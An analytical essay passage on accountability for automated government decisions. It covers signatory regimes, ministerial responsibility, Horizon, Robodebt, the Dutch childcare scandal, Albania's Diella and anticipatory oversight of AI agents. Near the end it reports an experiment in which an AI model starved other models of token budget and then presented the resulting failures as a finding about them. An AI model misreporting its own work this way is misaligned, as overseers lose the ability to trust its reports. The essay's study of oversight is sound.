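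She can't check every tablet, because testing a tablet usually destroys it. Under the EU's manufacturing guidelines, she may rely on the company's quality system and on other people's tests and audits, as long as she has continuing assurance that she is right to rely on them. If the records show an unexplained problem, she can refuse to sign, and the company then can't sell the batch.

The directive leaves penalties mainly to the member states. They may use administrative measures or professional discipline, and can suspend a Qualified Person during an investigation. Because national authorities handle these cases separately, it is hard to say how many people they have punished.

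The Qualified Person's job is more like the benefits official's than a chief executive's is, because both women sign for large batches. The official could copy the Qualified Person's method by properly checking a random sample of 300 claims. At half an hour per claim, this would take 150 hours, which fits into the month she now spends glancing at 10,000. If she found no errors, she could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in a hundred of that month's decisions were wrong. If one in a hundred were wrong, she would find about three errors, and one of those might lead her to the rule about back payments.

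But claims differ from one another much more than tablets do. A company makes a batch of tablets from the same ingredients by the same process, so a good sample is fairly strong evidence about any particular tablet. A sample of claims shows roughly how many decisions are wrong, but not which ones. The official could honestly certify the month's error rate but couldn't certify that this man's refusal was correct, so the man would still need a way to challenge it.

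### Whom a diligence standard protects

Punishing only people who failed to take proper care should keep the law from turning those who sign off on AI decisions into moral crumple zones. A bank manager who took all reasonable steps has a complete defence against the regulator, however angry her customers are. The worry is that she may also escape punishment for reasons unrelated to the care she took.

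A manager who is judged on whether she took reasonable steps can prepare her defence in advance. Simmons & Simmons mention that a number of firms are revisiting their "Reasonable Steps frameworks". Such a framework may well make managers more careful, but it can also produce evidence of care without the care itself. If the benefits agency made the official tick five boxes for every claim, it would have 50,000 ticks a month to show a tribunal, but she would have even less time to read each claim.

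Enforcement is also rare. That could mean that most signatories are careful because they fear punishment, or that they have learned there is little to fear. The number of cases can't show which is true without evidence on whether requiring a signature made company accounts more accurate or led banks to break fewer rules. Steinberg and Steinberg think the SEC has deliberately chosen not to pursue the heads of large companies for neglect. The SEC may also focus on small companies because it is easier to prove what the boss knew when the boss works a few desks away from the bookkeeper. If so, the executives furthest from the details are the least likely to be punished.

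The standard works even less well for the benefits official. If the law asks only for what a person in her position can do in under a minute, she will nearly always meet it, and her signature won't give anyone much reason for confidence. If it requires her to study every file, she will break it every month and become a moral crumple zone who also faces a legal penalty. No standard set for her can fix this, because other people set her workload and choose what she sees.

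The three regimes mostly avoid this problem by choosing signatories with real power. The chief executive can change the company's controls, the bank manager runs her part of the business, and the Qualified Person can stop a sale.

If the agency followed these examples, it would ask for a signature from the manager who set the official's workload, or from someone above him. Every quarter, the signer would certify that the people reviewing refusals have enough time and information to catch the wrongful ones. He could not honestly certify this with one official for 10,000 claims a month. He would face a penalty if he knew the certification was false or didn't bother to find out.

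## Who has answered for machine-made decisions in government

Under the convention of ministerial responsibility, ministers in Britain, Australia and countries with similar constitutions answer to parliament for what their departments do, even for things they didn't know about. So when a benefits agency refuses a claim, someone more powerful than its official already has to answer for the refusal.

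Ministerial responsibility produces explanations much more often than resignations. The textbook example of a resignation is Sir Thomas Dugdale, Britain's agriculture minister, who left office in 1954 after an inquiry criticised how his officials had handled farmland at Crichel Down in Dorset. In the debate that followed, the Home Secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, described the convention more narrowly. He said a minister must defend officials who carry out the minister's policy. If officials do something reprehensible without the minister's knowledge, the minister isn't to blame and needn't defend it, but must still give parliament an account of it.

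In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, and England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical formula to adjust the grades that teachers proposed. The formula lowered almost 40 percent of A-level grades. After days of protest the government abandoned it, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm". Within weeks the dispute led the head of Ofqual to resign and the government to remove the education department's top civil servant. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, stayed for another year. The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Artificial Intelligence Seminar* (2024), a note of a discussion among regulators and academics, records the objection that people in government knew what the formula would do and chose to use it, so the algorithm was "a distraction for the choice made".

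### Can software act in a minister's name?

Statutes often give a power to "the Secretary of State", although officials do nearly all the work. The English Court of Appeal accepted this practice in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). A senior official had signed a wartime order taking over a food company's factory, and the company objected that the minister had never considered the matter. The court upheld the order. Lord Greene reasoned that no minister could personally handle everything the law assigns to him, so an official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own. He added that a minister who left important work to an unsuitable official would have to answer for that in parliament.

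If the benefits official works under a statute of this kind, her signature makes the refusal the minister's decision. The law passes responsibility up to the minister, whereas in a moral crumple zone the blame stays with the person nearest the machine.

It is unclear whether the Carltona principle lets software decide for a minister, as it lets officials. Lord Greene's reason about accountability seems to extend to software, since parliament could question a minister who chose a bad system just as it could question one who chose a bad official. His reason about need is harder to extend. No minister could decide 10,000 claims a month, but an agency that already has staff to decide them can hardly say that it needs software, only that software would be cheaper or better. In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, warns government lawyers not to assume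 that the principle covers an automated system. Legislators usually gave these powers to ministers without thinking about machines.

Sales sees less difficulty where humans use AI as an aid, provided their oversight is meaningful in much the same sense as in the ICO's draft guidance. English courts have long held that someone with a discretionary power may not rubber-stamp another person's view. So if the benefits official has discretion and signs without exercising it, the refusal may be unlawful even if the system got the facts right.

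Casale (2021), in *Around the Black Box*, is more willing to apply the principle to machine learning, mainly because its limits would then apply too. She finds three in the case law:

- **Seriousness.** In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the order interning the Irish republican Gerry Adams in 1973 was invalid because a junior minister had made it. Parliament must have meant the Secretary of State to take so grave a decision personally.
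- **Seniority.** Two immigration inspectors could lawfully issue deportation notices in the Home Secretary's name partly because they had 22 and 24 years of experience. Casale suggests that consistent output might take the place of experience for software.
- **Accountability.** Prison staff couldn't authorise more than 72 hours of segregation in the Secretary of State's name, because the rule existed to make somebody outside the prison check.

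The last of these seems the most useful for sign-off. If a law requires approval to protect the claimant, the system that produced the refusal can't also approve it.

Casale's approach would let a court rule on a system that nobody can interpret, since the judges would ask only whether the minister could hand over that kind of decision. But the refused man still wouldn't learn whether the system had treated his back payment correctly. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, has begun a project on whether Britain needs new legislation. According to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*, the Commission thinks judicial review, the procedure for challenging official decisions in court, is poorly suited to automated ones.

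### Treating the computer's decision as a person's

Australia assigns responsibility for automated decisions by statute. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises departments on preparing legislation, states that a system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision and that a natural person, identified by position or title, must have ultimate responsibility. Legislators typically assign that responsibility with a deeming provision, which treats a decision made by the system as one made by the minister or department head.

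A deeming provision, which treats a machine's decision as the department head's own, gives a person whose claim was refused somebody to take to court and prevents the agency from arguing that nobody decided the claim. But it doesn't mean the department head knew anything about the claim. If the law treats her as having made 10,000 refusals a month that she never saw, she may be answerable for all of them, but it would be absurd to blame her for each one.

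The guidance requires a natural person, but it also lists "the entity itself" among the usual choices where the agency is a legal person in its own right. Similarly, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Accountability* asks Australian agencies to ensure that either the agency or the relevant decision-maker remains accountable when they use AI. A claimant may therefore learn only that the agency, rather than any named person, is responsible for the decision.

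No such clause applied in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office tax and interest. An official entered details into a template, and the computer produced a letter stating that the office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then told him he still owed the interest. The official had not read the letter before it went out and had not meant to waive anything.

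The Full Federal Court decided for the tax office, two to one. The majority held that a decision required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but no official had concluded that the interest should be waived. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to reflect how agencies now work, and that people have to be able to rely on the letters they receive.

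I think the dissent has the stronger argument. The tax office chose to send letters that nobody had read, and then benefited because nobody had read them. The majority's test would also cause problems for sign-off, because an official who signs a batch of claims unread has expressed a conclusion about each one without reaching it. A court that applied the test strictly might hold that she had decided none of them. Casale notes that UK law has no such test.

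### Horizon

From 1999 the Post Office, which the British government owns, installed an accounting system named Horizon in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches. They counted the cash and stock, and Horizon calculated how much there should have been. Bugs sometimes made Horizon's figure too high, so money appeared to be missing.

Sub-postmasters had to declare at the end of each accounting period that their branch's accounts were correct, and their contract made them liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon offered no on-screen way to dispute a shortfall. They could make up the money at once or agree to pay it later, and they could telephone a helpline, but the branch couldn't begin a new accounting period without closing the old one.

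Some sub-postmasters covered shortfalls from their own savings, and some declared cash they didn't have, hoping the error would correct itself. The Post Office then treated the false declarations as crimes. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, watched a shortfall double while she followed the helpline's instructions. The Post Office eventually accused her of taking £36,000. She pleaded guilty to false accounting after it agreed to drop the theft charge.

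British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. For most of that time, English criminal courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied the system, held most of that evidence. Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

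The sub-postmasters' case is a very clear example of a moral crumple zone. They couldn't inspect the software or correct its figures, and the shortfalls they signed for made the system look reliable. Those who signed declarations they knew to be false did wrong, but they did it because the Post Office had given them no honest way to keep their branches open, which is at least a strong excuse.

There was no responsibility gap either. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, concluded in July 2025 that some senior people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that Horizon could produce false shortfalls. He also found a real possibility that at least 13 people had killed themselves because of the scandal.

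The courts and parliament have done much more to clear the innocent than to punish anyone else. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024 parliament cancelled most of the remaining ones in England, Wales and Northern Ireland with a single Act. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive from 2012 to 2019, lost the honour awarded for her services to it. Police had charged no one over the prosecutions by the end of 2025, and no minister resigned. Ministers are harder to hold responsible when they can point to an organisation at arm's length, and successive ministers had answered complaints by saying that the Post Office ran its own affairs, although the government was its only shareholder.

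### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme used much simpler software. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other half and truthfully reports no income. Her annual income of A$19,500 averages A$750 a fortnight, so the system counts A$750 as income for every fortnight she was on benefits. The government then demands money back unless she can prove she didn't earn it, often with payslips several years old.

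Before the scheme, compliance officers looked into about 20,000 such discrepancies a year and could ask employers for records. At its height, the automated scheme began looking into about 20,000 a week. Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that it wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money. Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* links the scheme to a number of suicides.

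The government stopped relying on averaging in November 2019. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, found in July 2023 that the scheme had been unlawful. The Department of Social Services had received legal advice to that effect in 2014, before cabinet approved the scheme. A deeming provision in Australian social security law already made debts raised by computer count as the department head's decisions, but it did not make them lawful.

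Several inquiries have since examined individuals. These are the main results:

| Person | Role | Findings | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Morrison | Social services minister in 2015, later prime minister | Royal Commission: allowed cabinet to be misled. Corruption commission: no corrupt conduct | No penalty |
| Kathryn Campbell | Head of Human Services until 2017 | 12 breaches of the public service code; no corrupt conduct | Had left the public service, so no penalty under the code |
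| Renée Leon | Her successor, in charge when averaging ended | Breached the code | Had left the public service, so no penalty under the code |
| Mark Withnell | General manager at Human Services | Serious corrupt conduct in 2015 | Retired; no prosecution |
| Serena Wilson | Senior official at Social Services | Serious corrupt conduct in 2017 | Retired; no prosecution |

A taskforce found that 12 current and former public servants had breached the code of conduct 97 times over robodebt. According to SBS News' *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*, Campbell's breaches included failing to make sure the department sought legal advice and creating a culture that kept people from raising problems properly.

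The National Anti-Corruption Commission was slower to act on the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it in 2023. It at first declined to pursue them, saying the Royal Commission had already explored their conduct fully, as Curtis reported in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*. It changed course after its inspector criticised how it had reached that decision, and it published its findings in March 2026. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Withnell intentionally misled officers of the other department while they were preparing the cabinet submission, and Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating complaints about the scheme.

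The commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions they made during the investigation can't be used against them in a criminal court. Making people answer questions can therefore make it harder to punish them. That trade-off may have been worth it for the families who wanted an explanation, but it does not satisfy the wish for punishment that Danaher describes.

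How to judge Morrison's conduct depends on the standard applied. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the corruption commission attributed his failure to realise that his advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed this as clearing him of having misled cabinet. But the corruption commission was looking for corruption, whereas the Royal Commission had criticised him for failing to ask an obvious question, which a minister can do without being corrupt.

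Being misled is a good excuse under the knowledge condition, but ministerial responsibility is supposed to hold whatever the minister knew. If "my officials misled me" ends the matter, the convention fails in the cases where parliament needs it. Turnover makes it easier for ministers to escape responsibility. Four people held the human services post between the cabinet submission and the end of averaging, one of them twice. The last, Stuart Robert, told the Royal Commission that he had publicly defended the scheme despite private doubts, because a cabinet minister has to support government policy.

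Front-line staff did not become the scapegoats, perhaps because the scheme had removed the officer who used to check each debt. Some of them had tried to stop it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to Campbell in early 2017 to explain how the system was producing false debts, but the scheme ran for more than two more years. In 2026, a staff member at the agency that now runs these services alleged that it had mistreated her for taking part in the Royal Commission (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*).

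Recipients bore the burden of disproving a machine's arithmetic. The government has since paid for it too, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. There was no responsibility gap, since identifiable people knew about the legal problem or concealed it. Some of the right people were held responsible, but it took up to 11 years and they lost little beyond their reputations.

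### What Australia has legislated since

The Royal Commission recommended a general legal framework for automated decisions, but Australia still doesn't have one. In its consultation paper *Use of automated decision making by government*, the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise such decisions, only some of which include safeguards. The Royal Commission had strongly criticised this piecemeal approach.

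Parliament has since changed the national disability insurance scheme through a law passed on 19 August 2026, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). The bill let the head of the scheme's agency use computers to pay or reject claims and to approve some support plans, and it let the minister extend the list later, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes an amendment that requires the agency's head to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. Seven days' notice lets people learn that a system exists but is too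 short for them to test it.

A newer dispute concerns aged care, where in November 2025 the government made it compulsory to use a tool that sets people's level of funding from information collected by human assessors. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Ombudsman was investigating complaints about the tool by April 2026. According to *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), a page by the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney, no human could override the tool for most of a year. After a revolt in the Senate the government allowed corrections, but only of results that are "clearly incorrect".

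Neither the assessors nor the benefits official has both knowledge and control. The assessors have met the person and may well know that the result is wrong, but they have had no power to change it. The official has the power to refuse, but no time to find out whether the result is wrong.

Chaney introduced a private member's bill in September 2026 that would require human oversight of high-risk decisions, including the power to override them, and a right to quick review. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) notes that the bill would carry out two of the Royal Commission's recommendations. The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own framework.

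### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The whole Dutch cabinet resigned over the tax authority's treatment of parents, whom it had wrongly accused of cheating on childcare benefits for more than a decade. The authority could also reclaim a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, if a parent couldn't prove that she had paid a small part of the childcare costs herself. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 on what it called "unprecedented injustice", and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

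Software played a smaller part than many accounts suggest. Officials adopted the all-or-nothing rule because they believed the law required it, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. But from 2013 the authority also used a risk model, trained on earlier cases, to select applications for checking. For a time, one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications without being told why they had scored high, and could easily take the score itself as evidence of fraud.

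Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021. The ministers stayed on as caretakers before and after an election that was already due two months later. Rutte's party came first, and he formed another government and remained prime minister until 2024. Holding a whole cabinet responsible doesn't identify what any one member did wrong, which is the drawback Thompson saw in blaming whole organisations. Still, the government told parliament that it accepted responsibility, and voters could decide whether that was enough.

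Menno Snel, the junior minister in charge of the tax authority, had already resigned in December 2019. Eric Wiebes, who had held that post earlier, left the cabinet immediately instead of staying on as a caretaker minister. Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, gave up the leadership of the Labour Party, although he said he hadn't known that the authority was acting unlawfully. These departures are closer to the old ideal of ministerial responsibility than anything in the British or Australian cases.

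Officials mostly escaped punishment. Prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal case against the Dutch tax authority. The data protection regulator fined it €2.75 million in 2021 and €3.7 million in 2022, but the fines moved money from one part of the state to another. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, had warned in a 2017 memo that it was acting unlawfully and should compensate parents. Her superiors ignored the memo. In 2024 she became the junior minister responsible for redress.

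The right level of government answered for the mistakes in this case, but some others who shared responsibility did not. By then, the mistakes had been harming the families for years.

### Mostly simple software

Of these systems, only the Dutch risk model learned from data. Horizon was ordinary accounting software with bugs. Robodebt matched two sets of records and did simple division. Ofqual's formula followed rules that its statisticians had written.

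None of the three scandals supports Matthias's argument that learning machines leave nobody responsible. In each, somebody knew the results were unreliable or unlawful, or could have found out by asking. People chose the inputs even for the Dutch model, and people also wrote the rule that ruined most of the families.

The institutions' behavior is the part that carries over to AI, because little of it depended on the type of software. They made people disprove the machine's result while withholding the evidence, and they ignored staff who warned them. The officials and companies who controlled the information also had the most to lose from releasing it.

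Machine-learning systems could make this worse. Anyone could show Robodebt's error with one line of arithmetic, and the government still took more than three years to stop it. A claimant refused by a neural network would have no such simple proof. A more accurate system might even leave the people it still harms in a weaker position. The sub-postmasters eventually found hundreds of others with the same story, but someone harmed by a rare error may be the only one, and a tribunal that knows the system is nearly always right may not believe him.

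A more hopeful difference is that an agency can test a frozen AI system on thousands of old cases before using it. But the Australian government had legal advice before it launched Robodebt, and the advice didn't help because people withheld it. Test results can be withheld in the same way unless somebody outside the agency can see them.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama of Albania announced that an AI system named Diella would join his cabinet as minister for public procurement. The state's information technology agency had originally built Diella, with Microsoft's help, as an assistant for the government's website. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions about public tenders and free them of corruption.

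President Bajram Begaj's decree on the new government was more conventional than the announcement. It made Rama responsible for the creation and functioning of the "virtual minister" and gave Diella no responsibility of its own. A named person who chose the system himself is therefore responsible for it, which is a better starting point than most automated decisions have.

But being responsible for how a system works is different from being responsible for each contract it helps award. If Diella gave a road contract to the wrong bidder, parliament could ask Rama why he had relied on it. The losing company would need someone who could examine its bid and reverse the award, and the decree doesn't identify that person.

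Diella's first year also showed that software's inability to take bribes guarantees little, because the people who build it and decide what information it receives can take them. In September 2026, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation for an alleged bid-rigging scheme. Nobody has suggested that Diella itself rigged anything.

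Rama has also described a more modest arrangement than the one he first announced. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government page about a new procurement system, reports that he said technology will support every stage of the process but humans will still make the decisions. In the same speech, he said Diella would gather each company's records from more than 40 public registers and supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids.

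It is too early to say which pattern Albania will follow, because nobody is known to have had to answer for a wrongful award there. But the arrangement could produce a moral crumple zone. A procurement officer who approves a contract will be the human decision-maker, although Diella will have assembled the file and supervised the evaluation. If the officer can reopen the evaluation and consult the original records, she may deserve to answer for the result. Otherwise she will be in much the same position as the benefits official, and if she refuses to approve a contract, she will have to explain why she disagreed with a minister.

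## What an official could answer for when the AI decides better

So far, the benefits official's one advantage over her system has been that, given the payslips and enough time, she could see that a back payment wasn't a wage. Suppose she loses that advantage, and the system decides more accurately than anyone who could sign for it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a study for the evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities AI models need for AI research are improving rapidly. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six recent models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real work tasks.

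Deciding whether someone's income is low enough for a benefit is a much narrower job, so an agency might have such a system sooner. Say it gets 50 of 10,000 monthly claims wrong, where officials working by hand, with all the time they needed, would get 500 wrong. An official still signs every decision. Her difficulty can be put as an argument:

1. The system decides more accurately than any official who could sign for it.
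2. An official who always signs adds no control over its decisions.
3. An official who overrides it makes the decisions worse on average.
4. Nobody deserves blame for a decision she had no control over.
5. So blaming an official for a single wrongful refusal is unfair if she always signs, and if it makes her override more often, it rewards worse decisions.

### Better at what, and for whom?

A system can be more accurate than an official only where there is a right answer. How much a man earned in June has a right answer, but perhaps whether his troubles amount to "exceptional hardship" does not. AI models also seem weaker at judgment than at checkable work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models did worse than humans at scoring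 philosophical arguments. Neither task is much like assessing hardship, but an agency should still test a system's judgment separately from its calculations before letting it decide hardship claims.

The agency also has to measure the system's accuracy, probably by testing it on old claims that officials have already decided. Those officials made mistakes. If the officials and the system each get one claim in 200 wrong, the system will appear to get about one in 100 wrong, and half of those apparent errors will be the officials'. Similarly, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does not report how long a task models can complete 99 percent of the time, because a few broken test tasks would distort the result.

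The second premise is ambiguous. An official may have signed 10,000 decisions in a row because she would sign anything, or because she would have stopped a plainly wrong one and none came up. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses a test from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, in which a system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change the system's behavior. By that test, an official who would have stopped a wrong decision adds some control even if she never objects, as a lifeguard does on a day when nobody gets into trouble. The benefits official's workload leaves her less than a minute per claim, which makes her closer to someone who would sign anything, however good the AI is.

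The third premise is mostly right about scattered objections, as the error calculation for 10,000 claims showed. But an average can hide a group of people for whom the system is much worse. Suppose the errors fall like this:

| | Claims | System's errors | Officials' errors by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with irregular payments | 200 | 40 (20%) | 10 (5%) |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 10 (0.1%) | 490 (5%) |
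| Total | 10,000 | 50 (0.5%) | 500 (5%) |

Overall, the system makes a tenth as many mistakes as the officials, but it makes four times as many on the 200 claims from people with irregular payments. If officials decided those claims and the system decided the rest, total errors would fall from 50 to 20. An official will do a lot of good by taking the whole group away from the system, but will probably do harm by overriding it on a hunch.

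Random checks would hardly reveal this. A random sample of 300 claims would include about six people with irregular payments and only one or two errors of any kind. A sample of 100 claims from people with irregular payments would turn up about 20 errors, but someone has to think to look there. Complaints from claimants are probably the best clue. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people who defer to an AI should still be ready to step in when evidence emerges that it is mistaken or working outside its domain. Many similar complaints would be such evidence.

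The agency can't test every possible group, so even if the system beats officials for every group tested, it might do worse than them for others.

Some errors may be beyond any human reviewer. Suppose the system refuses a man's claim because it wrongly infers from 400 employers' records that he was working, and a specialist with the whole file and a week to review it would have agreed. No reviewer deserves blame for that refusal, because no review could have stopped it. The man may still prove next month that he was in hospital. If 30 other people in the same town prove something similar, the agency has a pattern to act on, although it couldn't have recognised any one of the errors in isolation. If nobody ever discovers the error, he is worse off, and no theory of responsibility helps because nobody knows there is anything to answer for.

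The fourth premise holds as long as it includes control that someone had earlier. But the conclusion overlooks cases where the official had a specific warning. If the man's payslips were on her desk and plainly contradicted the system, and she signed anyway, it isn't unfair to blame her, and doing so encourages officials to override the system when that improves decisions. The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that nobody should blame an official for one decision by a system that decides better than she does, unless she had such a warning.

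### Moving responsibility to where the control is

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on how a sign-off can be more than a formality, holds that responsibility must match actual control and authority. An agency can meet this requirement by giving the signatory more control or by giving the responsibility to people who already have that control. When the system decides better than she does, giving her more control over each decision is a poor remedy, because she will usually be wrong when she overrules it.

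*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same idea to an AI agent that services loans. The agent proposed freezing customers' accounts, and a reviewer who handled 300 proposals a day approved the freezes. On this view, the organisation that deployed the agent remains accountable, and the reviewer's approvals are evidence that it designed its oversight badly. The fault arose earlier, when the agent relied on an inference about the customers, so that is the step to fix.

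A person can control a system without approving everything it does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists alternatives such as limited permissions, automated monitoring and tested emergency procedures. An official could have real control over those even if the system decides every individual claim better than she does.

### Signing for the system

Baum and colleagues develop this idea for AI agents, but it also applies to a benefits system. Their example is the head of a research group whose AI agent manages her correspondence. If she approves each message, the agent saves her no time. If she lets it run and reads a monthly summary, she will notice problems too late. Each meeting it declines is declined for a decent reason, such as a full diary. Over a week, though, the people it turns away are mostly students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She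 would never have agreed to that as a policy, but she could not have spotted it from any single refusal.

They propose anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets the conditions before the agent acts, inspects what it did, and revises the conditions. They call the conditions a normative agenda, and it has four kinds of content. For the benefits agency, these might be:

- purposes, such as paying everyone who qualifies and treating a wrongful refusal as worse than a wrongful payment;
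- limits on authority, such as a ban on refusing anyone on the basis of records more than three months old;
- considerations for cases the rules don't settle, such as whether the claimant is about to lose a home;
- triggers for handing a claim to a person, such as any payment more than twice the claimant's usual income.

The signatory would sign a few pages like this, together with the test results, instead of 10,000 decisions. That gives her something she can control. She might never spot the man's back payment among the month's claims, but she has weeks to ask what the system does with unusual payments and to test it on a few.

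Problems in the setup can also be easier for a person to find than errors in the results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave other models a token budget (the amount of text they could process) so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. Checking the budget would reveal the mistake to someone who might otherwise believe the finding. A benefits system could likewise treat a record that failed to load as a sign that the claimant was hiding something.

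Baum and colleagues also say who answers when something goes wrong. If the signatory set reasonable conditions and inspected the results properly, she owes the man an account but deserves no blame. If she was careless about either, she can deserve blame. If the conditions were reasonable but the system didn't follow them, its provider has to answer for that. They add that the system must be able to take in conditions stated as reasons, leave records a person can read, and respond reliably when she changes the conditions. An agency whose system can't do these things should postpone using it.

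The signatory may sign for a system she doesn't understand, which would only move the old formality to a higher level. Baum and colleagues warn of "oversight theatre", in which a handsome document and regular inspections change nothing. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) suggest a fairly demanding way to detect it. When an organisation is asked about control, they want its answer to include a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a way to stop the system that somebody has used or tested under observation. In their view, an organisation that has never stopped anything should admit it instead of describing its procedures. The number they find most telling is how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them.

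Officials can be held to account for how they use an AI system only if outsiders can examine it. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025), in *The Inscrutable Code?*, report that the British government has used at least 55 automated systems, many of them not well understood, and argue that parliament and the courts are poorly equipped to scrutinise them. They propose requiring an impact assessment before the government builds or buys a system, and giving courts an audit of the system when somebody challenges its decisions. An official who signs an assessment is less likely to copy the supplier's claims if she expects opposing lawyers to read it.

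A harder problem is that the account covers one person supervising her own agents. Baum and colleagues say it would need further work before it applied to several people who share oversight, or to an institution. Both descriptions fit a benefits agency, where the minister sets the budget, lawyers interpret the rules, and the signatory may inherit conditions she would never have chosen. The natural fix is for her to sign only for the conditions she can change, and for the minister to sign for the budget. But somebody then has to make sure that the separate signatures together cover the whole system.

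### Answering while the state pays

Another approach separates the explanation from the punishment. A named person explains the decision to the man, nobody blames her for an error she couldn't have prevented, and the state compensates him without requiring him to prove fault. New Zealand has treated accidental injuries in roughly this way since 1974, and in exchange, injured people mostly can't sue. This gets money to the man quickly and gives her less reason to hide what went wrong.

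Kiener holds that people can owe an answer for a harm without being at fault. Shoemaker objects that nobody is answerable for a harm she had no opportunity to respond to. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply, which distinguishes the chance to notice a reason at the moment of acting from the earlier chance to take precautions. The lorry driver had plenty of chances to check his brakes, even though he had no chance to avoid the child. The official who signs batches has little or no chance of either kind. The reply therefore gives much stronger support for making the manager who set the system's conditions answerable than for making the official answerable.

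The man still has a right to an answer even though nobody can reconstruct how the system reached its decision. Baum and colleagues allow several kinds of answer, including a justification, an excuse and, where nothing better is available, an apology.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would object that this is only half of accountability. A record of who decided gives people someone to question, but if the explanation can't lead to any consequence, "the name is decoration". This objection is strong against an agency that appoints a sympathetic person to say sorry, but weaker if the official can order a correction, since Rosenbacke and colleagues count correction and institutional change as consequences, along with sanctions. The agency could also pay the compensation from the budget of the unit that runs the system. That would give the unit's managers a reason to fix the rule, but also to reject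 valid complaints, so somebody else should decide them.

### Making the developer or the ministry liable

If the people who can fix the system had to pay for its mistakes, they would have a financial reason to fix it even when no official was to blame. Suppose each wrongful refusal costs the ministry £3,000, and the rule about back payments causes 40 a month. The ministry would lose £120,000 a month, so a £500,000 repair would pay for itself in under five months.

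Liability is less likely to prompt repairs when errors are rare. If a fault in the system wrongs one person a year, paying that person £3,000 will be cheaper each year than repairing the fault.

It is also unclear which of them should pay. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) makes developers responsible for design flaws, organisations that deploy a system responsible for using it inappropriately, and users responsible for operating mistakes. The failure to recognise the back payment could count as a design flaw or as inappropriate use. The developer might say that it built the system for regular wages and the agency used it on everyone. The agency might say that a benefits system that can't recognise a back payment is defective. The man, who can't pay his rent, would have to wait while they argued. He would be better off if the ministry paid him at once and then tried to recover the money from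 the developer, since the ministry can afford lawyers.

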